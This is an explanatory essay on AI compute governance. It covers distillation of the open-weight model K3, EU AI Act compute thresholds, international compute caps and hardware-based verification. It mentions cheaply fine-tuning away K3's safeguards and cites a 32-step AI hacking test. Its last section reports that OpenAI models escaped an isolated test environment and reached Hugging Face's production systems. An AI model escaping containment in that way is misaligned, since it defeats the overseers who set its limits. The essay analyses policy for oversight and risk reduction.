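Some people conclude that governments should focus on adapting to widely available AI, because they can't keep any capability contained for long. Pilz and colleagues' access effect supports this view, since falling costs would spread dangerous capabilities even if nobody published weights or distilled a model.

Hacking is one reason preparation is urgent. In the joint British and American tests, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, but anyone with enough chips can retry K3 as often as they like. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate that a full attempt at a similar simulated attack costs about £65 with a leading public model.

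According to the same paper, AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Ordinary security work protects against these whichever model the attacker uses. Companies with more compute can also run better models, and more copies of them, to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

Biological threats are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design. They suggest restricting the materials an attacker would need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences don't depend on controlling models, but they take time to set up. A software company may be able to fix a flaw in four months, but a hospital probably can't replace all its old equipment in that time. Chip controls can provide the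 delay that adaptation needs, so the option of adapting is a poor reason to abandon them.

### Do training-compute thresholds cover distilled models?

Safety regulators also use compute to decide which models to scrutinize. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. By the earlier estimate, K3's pretraining took 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Moonshot would have these duties if it supplied K3 in the EU.

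A student trained on K3's answers might not be. Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers must count the compute behind any existing weights they build on and the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But it may leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data or to train a parent model used for distillation.

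Suppose a developer takes Qwen2.5-32B, has K3 write four times as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning set contained, and trains on the best quarter.

| Work | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating K3's answers, including rejected ones | 3.6 × 10²¹ | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| Pretraining K3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No |

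The counted total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. Including K3's pretraining would bring it to twice the threshold. The rule on synthetic data makes hardly any difference, because generating even a large training set takes little compute. The high estimate for Alibaba's exchanges is 755 billion tokens. If Claude had 100 billion active weights (an invented figure), generating that many tokens would take 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5% of the threshold.

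Counting a teacher's compute toward its student's total could classify a weak model as highly advanced. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored well below GPT-4o in graduate science, but a small model like it would pass the threshold if its teacher had used enough compute. The Commission can instead designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This is a sensible way to deal with distilled models, but it may come too late for those with open weights. A developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but a distiller that stays below it gives no such warning, so regulators may first test the model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

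People who modify a published model are mostly exempt from the rules as well. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for K3 would be about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so someone could remove K3's safeguards while staying far below that threshold.

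Compute can also improve a model after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute during use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it.

Regulators can't close these gaps just by changing the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, in its median forecast, that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A higher threshold would keep regulators' workload manageable but miss more distilled models. Hooker would adjust the threshold automatically each year and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as one tool among many and want to supplement them with capability thresholds.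 Both proposals keep compute thresholds but add other measures. Regulators can use compute to choose which large models to examine before release, but they need tests to find strong distilled models.

### What an international compute cap would miss

Some researchers want countries to agree to limit training compute, to prevent or delay the development of AI more capable than humans. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid another run the size of K3's, but K3 would remain available. If the cap covered only new compute, a developer could legally train K3 with another 10²⁵ operations, more than half the compute used to pretrain it. If the cap included the compute behind reused weights, as the EU's guidelines do, any further training of K3 would exceed it. To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to find fine-tuning runs that use a few chips for a few days.

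Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap on compute. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt to AI development would have to restrict research as well as chips. He cites a study of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas fail when developers try them at full scale, so a cap on computing power would still slow research by preventing large tests.

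Scher lists 28 ways to make research restrictions more credible, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspections of code and limits on the spread of models that can do AI research. These measures would intrude on researchers far more than chip licences do. The limits on models would also come too late for any such model whose weights were already public.

Special hardware could help detect the secret training of leading models, but it would be less reliable at detecting the theft of their weights. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (2025) discusses AI chips with an extra processor that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. A country that wanted to train a leading model secretly would have to tamper with many such chips. If inspectors tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of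 1,000 compromised devices. But a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model's weights, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Open-weight models can be copied without tampering with any chips, because their weights are already public.

Even a perfectly enforced freeze on compute would not preserve the leaders' advantage forever. If everyone's compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a follower with 40% of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about ten months, and one with 10% would need about 25 months. In practice the improvement would probably slow, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Still, Pilz and colleagues warn that during a long pause more and more developers would become able to build the models the pause was meant to prevent.

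### What hardware limits can still do

A company that downloads public weights still needs chips to run them. Pilz and colleagues point out that compute determines how many copies of a model a developer can run as well as how capable the model is. Suppose the 64-chip system that Moonshot recommends for K3 can run 500 agents at once (an invented figure). At that rate, a million agents would need 128,000 chips, and the roughly 750 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering the November rule would support nearly 6,000 agents.

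Hardware limits won't stop small groups from misusing a public model, because these groups can still get enough computing power for a serious hacking operation. The limits can restrict uses that need enormous numbers of copies, such as replacing a large workforce or running a research programme with hundreds of thousands of AI agents. They also restrict how far a user can improve a weaker model by giving it more computing power for each answer.

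Hardware limits are most effective against new frontier training, because nobody can download or distil a model that doesn't exist yet. Training a frontier model takes thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Governments can find clusters of that size far more easily than eight H100s, and can require the operator to explain what it is training and to test the result before release.

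Chip controls on China apply this advantage to only some of the developers who matter. Pilz and colleagues reason that dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the models of developers with the most compute, and those developers are mainly American. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The incident involved neither distillation nor open weights, and no export rule would have prevented it. Governments that want to use hardware to make AI safer would also have to oversee the largest training clusters in their own countries.
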